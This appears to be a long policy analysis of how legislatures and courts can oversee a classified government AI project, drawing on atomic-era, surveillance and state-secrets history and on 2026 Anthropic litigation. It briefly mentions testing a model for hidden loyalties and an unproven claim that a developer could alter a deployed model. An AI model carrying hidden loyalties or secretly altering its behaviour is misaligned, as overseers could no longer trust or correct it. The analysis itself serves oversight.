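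Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on another appropriations subcommittee, was harder to satisfy. He often traveled to military sites at his own expense to look for waste, but officials would not let him into Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. He threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson met with Engel and two colleagues and said that he himself did not know what the project was. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, and to let a few discreet members tour the main sites. Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge. General Groves claimed that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, but Edmondson warns that some of what Groves said is unreliable.

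As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee investigating waste in war spending. The committee decided to inspect the plutonium site near Pasco, Washington, but the War Department refused, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the matter. Truman learned what the plant was for after he became president.

Engel had some leverage because nobody had told him about the bomb. He could threaten to complain in public, whereas the leaders who knew had promised to stay silent. The Federation of American Scientists considers the project a template for later secret programs, including their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

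### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war, Congress gave itself a legal right to be told about atomic work. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. The committee had its own cleared staff and received atomic energy bills from both chambers.

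The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy used its access largely to push for bigger nuclear programs. Brien McMahon, its chairman from 1949, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, which the Atomic Energy Commission's own scientific advisers opposed. Members kept supporting a nuclear-powered bomber that had cost about $1 billion and had never flown on nuclear power when John F. Kennedy canceled it in 1961. They also promoted civilian reactors so steadily that critics doubted they could judge reactor safety. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

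Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could act as a check on the secret nuclear weapons program. In late 1960, several members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. They found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, sometimes guarded by only one American soldier with a rifle. They reported this to Kennedy, who in 1962 ordered locks that would stop anyone without a code from using American nuclear weapons in Europe. The members could inspect the weapons in person with an expert and take the problem straight to the president. A committee overseeing AI would need similar access to find out who could actually give orders to a secret model.

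Access was probably not the only reason the members were advocates. Those who cared most about atomic energy, or had atomic plants in their states, sought seats on the committee. Secrecy made their enthusiasm matter more, because skeptical colleagues could not see the evidence and had trouble arguing with them. The committee was therefore much better at correcting how the government handled nuclear weapons than at questioning how many it needed.

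### Who learns about secret programs now

Congress can learn about a secret program through several channels, and which one applies depends mainly on the agency running it and the kind of activity.

The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. By law, the president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. The same law requires agencies to protect exceptionally sensitive matters, and presidents have cited that clause to justify telling fewer people.

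In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit notice of a covert action, meaning a secret operation to influence events abroad, to eight members of Congress: the top Democrat and Republican in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. Since 2010, the president has also had to give the intelligence committees' other members a general description of the operation. Training an AI model would not be covert action, so this rule would not justify limiting notice of an AI project to eight people, although a president might limit it anyway.

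The Defense Department must report on its special access programs to the armed services and appropriations committees each year and give them 30 days' notice before starting a new one. If the normal report would harm national security, the defense secretary can waive it and then tells only the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The Energy Department has similar rules for its own special access programs.

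| Channel | Who is told | Staff help | What a member can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | All committee members | Cleared committee staff | Question officials in closed session, change funding, propose disclosure |
| Notice to eight leaders | Party and intelligence committee leaders | Usually none | Object privately |
| Special access program | Armed services and appropriations committees | A few cleared committee staff | Cut funding or attach conditions |
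| Waived special access program | Chairs and senior minority members of those committees | At most a few senior aides | Object privately, or try to block funding |
| Classified budget annex | The committees that write it, and other members who ask to read it | Rarely a member's own aides | Vote on the bill without describing the annex |
| GAO audit | The committee that requested it | GAO's cleared auditors | Use any findings that GAO can release |

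The public text of an intelligence or defense bill leaves out most of the spending amounts. For example, the table of contents of the U.S. *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a "Classified schedule of authorizations". Secret annexes can also limit the effect of a public vote. In 2003 Congress ended Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. The law made an exception for certain tools described in a classified annex, and some of the research continued at the NSA. A public vote to end an AI project could similarly leave parts of it running.

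GAO, Congress's audit office, has staff who could examine an AI project's costs and technical claims. But the intelligence agencies' rules generally keep it from reviewing core intelligence operations and intelligence funding, on the ground that the intelligence committees oversee those. GAO would have a better chance of auditing a project at the Defense or Energy Department.

A member who learns something alarming has a few ways to act. The intelligence committee in each chamber can vote to disclose classified information. Each chamber also has a procedure for settling a president's objection, though neither is known to have used it to override a president. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. A member who did the same today could avoid prison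 but lose a committee seat and all further access, so this protection is useful mainly for a single disclosure that the member thinks justifies those losses.

Edmondson is not sure that modern incentives would prevent another hidden appropriation. People in Congress told her that someone would now go straight to the press, but officials would tell senior members of the national security committees, who in her experience tend to keep secrets.

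### What informed members could do about surveillance

The surveillance programs begun after the September 2001 attacks are good modern evidence of what happens when only a few members of Congress know about a classified program. In October 2001, George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without warrants. Officials briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees and later a few others, but not the full committees.

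Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter after a briefing in July 2003. He said he felt unable to evaluate the program because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff or a lawyer. He put a copy of the letter in a committee safe. Nobody outside the small group learned of his doubts until December 2005, when the *New York Times* revealed the program and he released the letter. This difficulty would be worse with an AI project, since a senator alone in a briefing could hardly judge whether a test for a model's hidden loyalties was any good.

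Briefing whole committees helped less than one might expect. The NSA also collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, under a secret court's interpretation of the Patriot Act. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who were on the intelligence committee, thought the public would be outraged to learn this. In a May 2011 debate on extending the law, they warned that the government had secretly reinterpreted it, but they could not explain how. Without details, their colleagues had little reason to change their votes.

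The administration had prepared a classified explanation for any member to read before that vote. The House Intelligence Committee did not pass the offer on to the rest of the House. It held briefings instead, but many new members voted without having read the document.

At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not say so publicly without revealing a secret. Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the court order to journalists. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

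Private pressure did work once. Senators Wyden and Udall repeatedly asked officials for evidence that a similar program, which collected email records, was useful. The administration shut it down in 2011, before the leaks, and the senators believed their questions had contributed. Informed members can sometimes stop a program that its managers cannot defend. A secret AI project that produced impressive results would be much harder to stop this way, even if a few people were misusing it.

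### Looking for an AI project in the budget

If the project were large enough, its funding would be harder to hide than a legal interpretation. Since 2007 the law has required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to publish the total that Congress appropriates each year for the National Intelligence Program. The president can waive publication, but must tell the intelligence committees in an unclassified statement, so even the waiver would attract attention.

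The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA and for strategic intelligence work at agencies such as the NSA. A separate Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence work that meets the armed forces' own needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that some programs have received money from both. The full cost of an AI project might therefore not appear in either total.

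Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The fiscal 2027 requests for the national and military intelligence programs give a better combined total because they cover the same year. The administration requested $81.9 billion for the national program, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), and $50.0 billion for the military program, according to the *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* from the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name). The two requests total $131.9 billion.

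If the government built its own frontier-scale AI project at the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy, it would spend about $100 billion a year today. That is more than the whole national intelligence program and 76 percent of the two intelligence budget requests combined. The government could fit the project inside those programs only by cutting most of their other work or letting the published totals nearly double.

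Officials could try to hide the money in the wider defense budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives the bill's total as about $1.07 trillion, so the project would take more than 9 percent. The project would also cost over twice as much as the $47.2 billion for additional munitions listed in the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. Hundreds of members with bases and arms factories in their districts would notice spending that large and want to know why the money was not going to their districts, though they might never learn how good the models were.

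A smaller project would be much easier to hide. The $800 million of 1944 was about 1 percent of annual US defense spending at the time, and the same share of the 2027 bill would be $10.7 billion. Outsiders may learn nothing from a change of that size. Congress appropriated $30.9 billion for military intelligence for 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026), and the 2027 request is $19.1 billion higher. The Department of War has published the totals but says all the details remain classified. There is no sign that the increase is for a secret AI project, but the public could not tell if it were.

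A company's data centers would hide much more, because investors have already paid for them. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year and Microsoft about $170 billion. Amazon alone would spend far more than the government had requested for all its intelligence programs. If a company with Microsoft's capital budget set aside a tenth of it for a classified project, the project would have $17 billion worth of new facilities that Congress had never funded.

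| Hypothetical project | Federal cost per year | Share of 2027 intelligence requests | Likely effect on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government builds its own data centers | $100 billion | 76 percent | Many members notice the spending |
| Government spends the 1944 share of the defense budget | $10.7 billion | 8 percent | Senior appropriators know, and others may not |
| Company supplies the data centers and an agency pays for access | $2 billion, as an assumption | 1.5 percent | A few members see a classified contract |

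The agency might even pay nothing. Federal law generally stops agencies from accepting voluntary services, partly so that they can't run up bills for Congress to pay later, but auditors have long allowed free services when the provider agrees in writing not to seek payment. A company that wanted government goodwill could therefore lend an agency its model and computing power without a new appropriation. Investors might not notice the arrangement either if officials used the 1977 securities provision to excuse the company from its usual bookkeeping.

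The budget is therefore a good way to detect the kind of project that Aschenbrenner proposed, with trillions of dollars in government money, but a poor way to detect nationalization through contracts, in which the government controls a model that private investors mostly pay for. In either case, legislators would learn little about the models' capabilities from appropriations records, because a budget line only shows what a project costs.

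### Lawmakers and the 2026 AI framework

The AI review under Executive Order 14409 cost the government so little that Congress could not track it through spending. No statute clearly required the White House to show the review's framework to a committee either, because the framework was unclassified and rules for companies' unreleased products are not obviously an intelligence activity or a special access program.

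In August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Mark Kelly of the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent the administration nine questions about its policy on restricting AI models. They argued that the executive branch must keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses powers delegated by Congress, such as export controls (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

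Some of the senators' questions were about basic facts, such as which officials judge a model's risks and whether independent experts can take part in the testing. The senators also asked how, under the laws on federal records and public access, the administration records its requests that a company change a model, including informal requests backed by the threat of export controls. If officials make these requests by telephone and keep no record, a later investigation would have to rely on what the people involved remembered and were willing to tell.

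The senators may have known more than their letter shows. Members of the intelligence committee may have had classified briefings that they could not mention, and Wyden's experience suggests why they might ask for answers in public anyway. But the participating companies clearly had better access to the framework than most of Congress did. Axios had reported that the White House would give details only to those companies, which left other policymakers to guess at them.

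Congress has been able to ask the companies directly. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff separate classified briefings on their newest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Staff could compare the two developers' accounts with each other and with the government's. In March, senators asked AI companies what responsibility they would have to tell Congress if the Defense Department used their products unlawfully, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). A company with its own lawyers and a reputation to protect might warn Congress of such use. If a single classified project replaced the companies, Congress would lose this source of information outside the government.

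The intelligence committees have promoted AI as well as overseen it. The House committee approved its fiscal 2027 intelligence bill behind closed doors in July. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported that the bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and give their inspector general new powers. The bill also seeks to increase the agencies' use of AI, and *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) lists both AI and oversight reforms among its priorities. Rick Crawford, the committee's chairman, said that the committee had a heightened duty of oversight because the agencies work out of public view (House Intelligence Committee, 2026).

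The Senate committee had approved its own version in May by 14 votes to three. It combined support for the agencies' use of AI with more oversight, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, adds that his measures cover AI in potentially lethal decisions. The members who want the agencies to adopt AI quickly must therefore also judge whether the agencies use it well. The Joint Committee had a similar conflict, but the intelligence committees oversee many subjects, so they have less reason to become attached to one technology.

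### Mandatory notice and cleared experts

The five senators wanted Congress and the administration to write a public statute for reviewing frontier models. Such a statute could require the government to notify Congress regardless of which agency was involved or who owned the data center. The requirement might apply whenever the government took control of a model above a set capability, limited such a model's release or asked a company to reserve a large share of its computing power for secret work. Without the last condition, the government could avoid notifying Congress by using a company's facilities, just as it could avoid needing an appropriation.

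The duty to report to Congress should also apply to companies, because officials have sometimes disobeyed notice laws. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress, although the law required notice "in a timely fashion". Congress learned of the sales ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. If a company also had to report, officials would need its cooperation to hide an AI arrangement from Congress, and executives who agreed to hide it would risk penalties.

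Notifying only eight congressional leaders might be reasonable for the first few weeks after a dangerous discovery, but it is much too narrow for a project that lasts for years. A time limit would help, after which the full committees would have to be told unless they voted to extend the restriction themselves. Under the current rule on covert action, the president can continue the restriction by explaining why it is needed, so the person with the most interest in secrecy decides.

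Members would also need help to understand what they were told. From 1972 to 1995 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which employed scientists and sometimes worked with classified material. Its 1988 study of missile defense examined whether the system's software could be trusted, but the office and the Pentagon could not agree on what was classified, so the office published the study without its last chapters. Even so, members with clearances could get an expert opinion from outside the program. Congress could rebuild such an office or give GAO a dedicated AI team with guaranteed access. The team should be able to run its own tests on a secret model, since the project's reports would only show what its managers had chosen to measure.

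Telling more people increases the risk of leaks. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost secret pages about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train. They came from a history that the Joint Committee's staff had written. But the most damaging leaks from the Manhattan Project came from people who worked on it. A few dozen cleared congressional experts would add little to the risk from thousands of project staff, especially if they examined the model at the project's site and never held a copy of its weights.

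Even with these changes, informed members would still be unable to warn their colleagues. Congress could let a set number of members request a short unclassified statement and require the committees to vote within a fixed time on whether to publish it. The statement might say only that a project exists, which committee oversees it and whether members of both parties have unresolved concerns. Wyden and Udall could have used such a procedure in 2011. A statement would not have revealed how the NSA collected phone records, but it would have given other senators an official reason to read the classified file.

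### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

Britain's Parliament has even less access, and it has paid for secret weapons without knowing it. From the early 1970s, successive governments worked on Chevaline, a program to help Britain's Polaris missiles get past Soviet defenses. The cost had reached about £1 billion by the time the defense secretary, Francis Pym, revealed the program to Parliament in January 1980. The Public Accounts Committee later criticized ministers for keeping it from Parliament for so long.

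The Intelligence and Security Committee, which Parliament created in 1994 and strengthened in 2013, oversees the intelligence agencies. Its nine members come from both houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament votes on the appointments. Members can read highly classified material with the help of a small cleared staff, but ministers may withhold sensitive information. The committee can generally examine operations only after they have ended, unless the government agrees otherwise.

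Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee cannot cut an agency's budget, so it has to rely on persuasion and publicity. It must send its reports to the prime minister before publication. The prime minister can remove material that would harm the agencies' work, but the published version must show where material was removed. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in Britain. He did not clear it until after the December election, and it was not published until July 2020. If a president delayed a report this way, an American committee could at least use the budget as leverage.

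For AI, the main weakness is the committee's remit. A memorandum with the prime minister lists the bodies the committee oversees, mostly the intelligence agencies and related parts of the Cabinet Office, Home Office and Ministry of Defence. The committee has complained for years that governments move national security work to other departments without updating the memorandum. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, belongs to the science department. The House of Commons committee that covers that department has no routine access to secret intelligence. If the institute's work became part of a classified project, Parliament might have no committee with both the remit to examine it and access to the classified information.

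## What courts can learn about a classified project

A judge, unlike a congressional committee, can't start an inquiry and has to wait for someone to sue. Suppose a civil liberties group suspects that an agency is using a secret AI model to read Americans' messages, and sues to stop it. The group must show that the program harms it, then prove its case with evidence that the government holds and may not let the group's lawyers see. Most lawsuits of this kind end before a judge considers whether the program is legal.

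### Showing an injury

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means an injury of its own that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), enacted in 2008, allowed the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who often talked to likely targets sued at once. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* in 2013.

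The majority held that a future injury counts only if it is "certainly impending". For the plaintiffs to be injured, the government would have to target their foreign contacts, use Section 702 rather than another power, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and pick up conversations with the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs could not prove that any of this would happen, because the government does not disclose whom it monitors. Some of them had flown abroad to talk in person, but the majority said they could not create an injury by spending money to avoid an uncertain one. Justice Stephen Breyer (2013) wrote in dissent that the harm was as likely as most future events people predict by common sense.

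The majority also rejected the idea that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was monitoring the plaintiffs, because a terrorist could then learn whether he was under surveillance by filing a lawsuit.

Less than four months later, Edward Snowden leaked a court order that named a Verizon company. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was a customer of that company, so it had standing to challenge the NSA's collection of call records, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled the program illegal. A leak about a secret AI model would help a plaintiff only if it were equally specific. The plaintiff would have to show that the agency had probably run the plaintiff's own messages through the model, not just that the model exists.

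The group also could not sue as taxpayers who object to secret spending. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), a taxpayer argued that the CIA's hidden budget violated the Constitution, which requires a regular public account of government spending. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue because his injury was no different from any other taxpayer's. It accepted that perhaps nobody could bring such a case, and left the matter to Congress and the voters.

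### The state secrets privilege

If the group did prove an injury, the government could still invoke the state secrets privilege, its right to withhold evidence from a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. The modern rules come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *US v Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire over Georgia and crashed. Nine of the 13 people aboard died, including three civilian observers whose widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show the report even to the trial judge, who ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three without reading the report.

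Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The judge should look harder at the claim when the plaintiff badly needs the evidence, but once the judge accepts that secrets are at stake, no need is great enough to overcome the privilege. If the circumstances alone show the danger, the judge should not insist on examining the evidence.

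The widows settled for $170,000, and the report was declassified in 1996, according to ABA Journal's *A state secrets doctrine is born on March 9, 1953*. One victim's daughter found it through the internet in 2000. The report contained little about the secret equipment but much about negligence, including the Air Force's failure to install heat shields that its own orders required. Yet Air Force officials had sworn that the records described a secret mission and would reveal secret equipment, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

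The families asked the courts to reopen the case and lost. In 2005 an appeals court reasoned that the Air Force might have meant to protect ordinary details of the B-29, which could have been useful to an enemy at the time. That may be right, but a judge could have tested the argument in 1950 by reading the report. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher holds that the Supreme Court should have ordered a private inspection of the report or ruled for the widows without one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security*. A secret AI project would raise the same difficulty, because a test report that describes a model's most dangerous ability might also record that managers had ignored a safety warning.

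If the government successfully invokes the state secrets privilege, the court excludes the privileged evidence. The case can sometimes continue without it, but judges dismiss a lawsuit if the secrets are central to it or if the government cannot defend itself without them.

The state secrets privilege can cover facts that almost everyone already believes. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay whom the CIA had tortured, wanted testimony from two former CIA contractors for a criminal investigation in Poland. The Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* explains that he had allegedly spent about nine months at a secret CIA site there. Journalists had reported on the site, and the European Court of Human Rights had found in 2014 that it existed. The Supreme Court still upheld the privilege in March 2022. The majority thought that if the contractors confirmed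 the site existed, it would amount to the CIA confirming it, and that foreign intelligence services might stop trusting the agency to keep their secrets. Howe's *Fractured majority allows government to withhold information on torture* reports that two justices from opposite ends of the Court dissented and that the ruling could make the privilege easier to use.

The ruling matters for an AI project that relies on companies, because the government could argue that an engineer at a contractor must not confirm the project in court, even if newspapers had described it in detail.

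The next day, the Court decided *FBI v. Fazaga*. Three Muslim men in California claimed that the FBI had used an informant to spy on them because of their religion. FISA lets a judge privately review the legality of some surveillance, and a lower court had held that this procedure replaced the privilege. According to Justia's *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, in part because the provision never mentions state secrets. Howe notes that the justices left open broader questions about the law. If Congress wanted judges to examine evidence about a secret AI project, it would therefore have to say explicitly that its procedure overrides the privilege.

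### Clearances for lawyers and experts

Federal judges can read classified evidence without a clearance, but the people who would help them understand it need one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance, and he asked a federal employment board to review the reasons. The Supreme Court held that the board could not, because predicting who will keep secrets is a judgment for the executive branch and nobody has a right to a clearance.

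The government has since relied on *Egan* in disputes unrelated to employment. In 2004 it accidentally sent lawyers for an Islamic charity, the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a classified document that apparently showed it had monitored them. They sued, and an appeals court ruled that they could not use the document or even their memories of it. When the trial judge later tried to let them see the evidence, officials found two of the lawyers suitable for clearances but decided they had no need to know. The judge eventually found enough public evidence for the charity to win, but it lost on appeal because the law did not permit that kind of suit against the government.

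A plaintiff's technical expert would face the same problem and would be harder to replace. Many lawyers in Washington hold clearances, but specialists who can examine a frontier model mostly work for AI companies, and those with clearances often depend on government contracts. If only the government's experts can see the model, the judge may have no independent expert to ask whether their explanation makes sense.

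Courts have started to put some limits on clearance decisions. In December 2025 a federal district judge blocked the Trump administration's revocation of a clearance held by Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, after finding that the decision was probably retaliation. The ruling doesn't give Zaid access to any particular file.

### Freedom-of-information suits

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request federal agency records and sue if the agency withholds them. The withholding is itself an injury, so requesters avoid the standing problem in *Clapper*. But the Act doesn't cover the president's closest advisers or the National Security Council staff, and it generally doesn't cover records held only by a company.

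The first exemption in the Freedom of Information Act covers properly classified information. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not review whether a record had been properly classified. Congress responded the next year by letting judges inspect records privately and decide that question for themselves. Judges still rarely overrule an agency, and they usually accept its sworn statement if it is reasonably specific, plausible and free of signs of bad faith.

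The third exemption covers information that another statute protects, including Restricted Data. An agency that relies on ordinary classification has to explain how disclosure could damage national security, but for Restricted Data it generally has to show only that the information belongs in the category. If Congress passed a born-secret law for AI, an agency could defend withholding AI information in the same way, and a judge would have much less to review.

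The NSA already has its own statute, which protects information about its activities even if nobody has classified it. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Congress Kept NSA Report Outside FOIA*, the Ninth Circuit let the agency withhold a nearly 60-year-old report on the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship that Israel attacked in 1967, because Congress had exempted such information from the Freedom of Information Act. So an AI project would be harder to investigate at the NSA than at the Energy Department, unless the project's records contained Restricted Data.

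An agency must still show a judge that it searched adequately, describe what it is withholding, connect each part to an exemption, and release whatever it can reasonably separate from the secrets. If it refuses to confirm or deny that records exist, it has to explain why an answer would cause harm. These duties sometimes force an agency to reveal a basic fact. In 2013 an appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had any records on drone strikes, because the president and other officials had discussed the strikes in public. The CIA then admitted that it had records but kept nearly all of them secret. Officials who discussed a secret AI project in public could similarly lose the power to deny that it exists, while still hiding its size and capabilities.

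### Where judges do see secrets

Criminal defendants can learn much more than civil plaintiffs. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a defendant who wants to use classified information must first notify the court. The judge holds a closed hearing on whether the information is relevant and admissible. The government may then offer an unclassified summary or admit certain facts instead, if the defendant would still have substantially the same ability to mount a defense. If no substitute is adequate and the attorney general still objects to disclosure, the judge can dismiss the charges.

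In a criminal case, the government may have to choose between keeping a secret and continuing the prosecution. In 1989 a judge ruled that Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief charged with lying about the Iran-contra affair, needed information about CIA operations for his defense. The attorney general refused to release it, which ended the case. In a civil case, the government can often keep the secret and still win. A cleared lawyer defending an engineer on trial for leaking model weights might therefore get more information about a secret AI project than any group that sued to stop the project.

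Judges who persist can also handle secrets in civil cases. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, sued after officials stopped her from boarding a plane. The government claimed the state secrets privilege over much of the evidence. Judge William Alsup read classified material privately, closed parts of the trial and ruled in her favor in 2014, eight years after she sued. An FBI agent had put her on the no-fly list by filling in a form incorrectly. Ibrahim knew she had been stopped at the airport, but someone whom a secret AI model had flagged for extra scrutiny might never notice.

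The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court routinely reviews secret programs. Congress created it in 1978, and the chief justice selects its 11 judges from the federal district courts. They rule on surveillance applications and review the rules for Section 702 surveillance each year. The court could examine an AI model that analyzed the results of this surveillance, but it has no authority over an AI project as such.

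The main objection to the court is that it usually hears only the government. In 2011 one of its judges complained that, for the third time in under three years, officials had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major program. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The judges had approved all four applications without an opposing party to look for what the government had left out.

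Since 2015 the court has had to appoint an outside adviser in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, unless it finds this inappropriate. Officials must also review its significant opinions for publication. This duty depends on the officials whom an opinion may embarrass. In October 2026 the Trump administration was breaking the law by hiding a court's rebuke of its Section 702 surveillance, argues Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

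### Plaintiffs with firsthand knowledge

A company that receives a binding order can easily show an injury, and it can get a real hearing in secret without telling its customers anything. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with a secret surveillance directive and fought it in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and then its court of review. The government asked for fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost. The review court published an edited opinion in 2009, but the public did not learn that the company was Yahoo until 2013.

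Anthropic's lawsuits over its exclusion from defense work were mostly public. The government had labeled the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. One, from 2018, gives a company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the label under the other statute in a California district court.

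Anthropic sued and obtained documents it had never seen. The formal determination under the 2018 law was dated 3 March but reached the company on 19 March, ten days after it sued, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). The only analysis behind the label at issue in California was a four-page memo, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Company executives explained in sworn statements that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and the government produced no contrary evidence. On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including its claim that the government had punished it for its speech.

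A month later, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law defines the risk more broadly, so the majority did not have to disagree with the California court. The majority also reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the military cannot keep using an old version forever. It also showed deference, writing that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

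There is no sign that the government invoked the state secrets privilege in either case. The appeals court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no sealed or classified filings. Officials had announced the exclusion on social media, so they had little left to hide. The government's loss in California shows why it helps to have an opponent with technical knowledge. A judge who had heard only from the government might have accepted that Anthropic could access deployed models.

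The California ruling also shows that a developer may know little about how its model is used. Anthropic cannot see the prompts that the Department of War sends to Claude, and its limits on military use are purely contractual. The company could tell a judge about the order it received and the model it supplied, but not whether the government had used the model unlawfully.

A company with a secret contract would be in a weaker position. Since an 1876 case about a Civil War spy's pay, the Supreme Court has barred lawsuits that depend on a secret espionage agreement. In 2011 it heard a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft contract, in which the builders blamed the government for withholding classified technology they needed. Because no court could safely examine that claim, the justices ruled that neither side could use the courts to recover money from the other. An AI company that accepted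 classified work could therefore lose its best chance to contest how the government treated it.

A dismissed employee would know more about the project's daily work but would have even less chance in court. *Egan* generally prevents judges from reviewing why she lost her clearance, though they can hear some constitutional claims. The privilege can defeat other claims. In 2005 an appeals court dismissed a race discrimination suit by Jeffrey Sterling, a CIA officer, because he could not prove it without revealing secret facts about his work and his colleagues' work. (Whistleblower laws provide other channels, mostly inside the government.)

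If the government wants to stop a researcher from publishing and she has signed no secrecy agreement, officials must go to court and overcome the First Amendment's presumption against prior restraint. She knows what her own paper contains, but, like Howard Morland, she may not see the government's evidence that it is dangerous.

The researcher would have a much harder case if her employer blocked the paper after a quiet request from the NSA. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court found that they lacked standing because they had not shown that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them future harm. An AI company could similarly say it had its own commercial reasons for keeping the work secret, and the researcher might not know about the request.

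The government is not publicly known to have used the state secrets privilege in any lawsuit from 2025 or 2026 to protect a decision about a frontier model. The nearest reported case concerns object-based identification software, whose owner accused the government of infringing a patent and copyrights. The government defeated the suit by invoking the privilege, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*. An AI developer who suspected that a classified project had copied its methods could lose the same way. The developer could show a judge its own code but would need secret evidence to prove what the project had used.

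### Cleared advocates and technical experts

In 2008 and 2009 members of Congress proposed bills that would have required judges to examine the evidence before accepting a claim of state secrets privilege, and would have let them appoint a cleared lawyer to represent a plaintiff who could not see it. None passed. Since 2013 Britain has let its civil courts consider secret evidence in closed hearings, where a cleared "special advocate" represents the excluded party. The advocate can challenge the evidence but, after seeing it, generally cannot discuss the case with that party without permission. For example, if the evidence showed that a model had flagged a man because of a trip abroad, the advocate might be unable to ask him whether he had made the trip.

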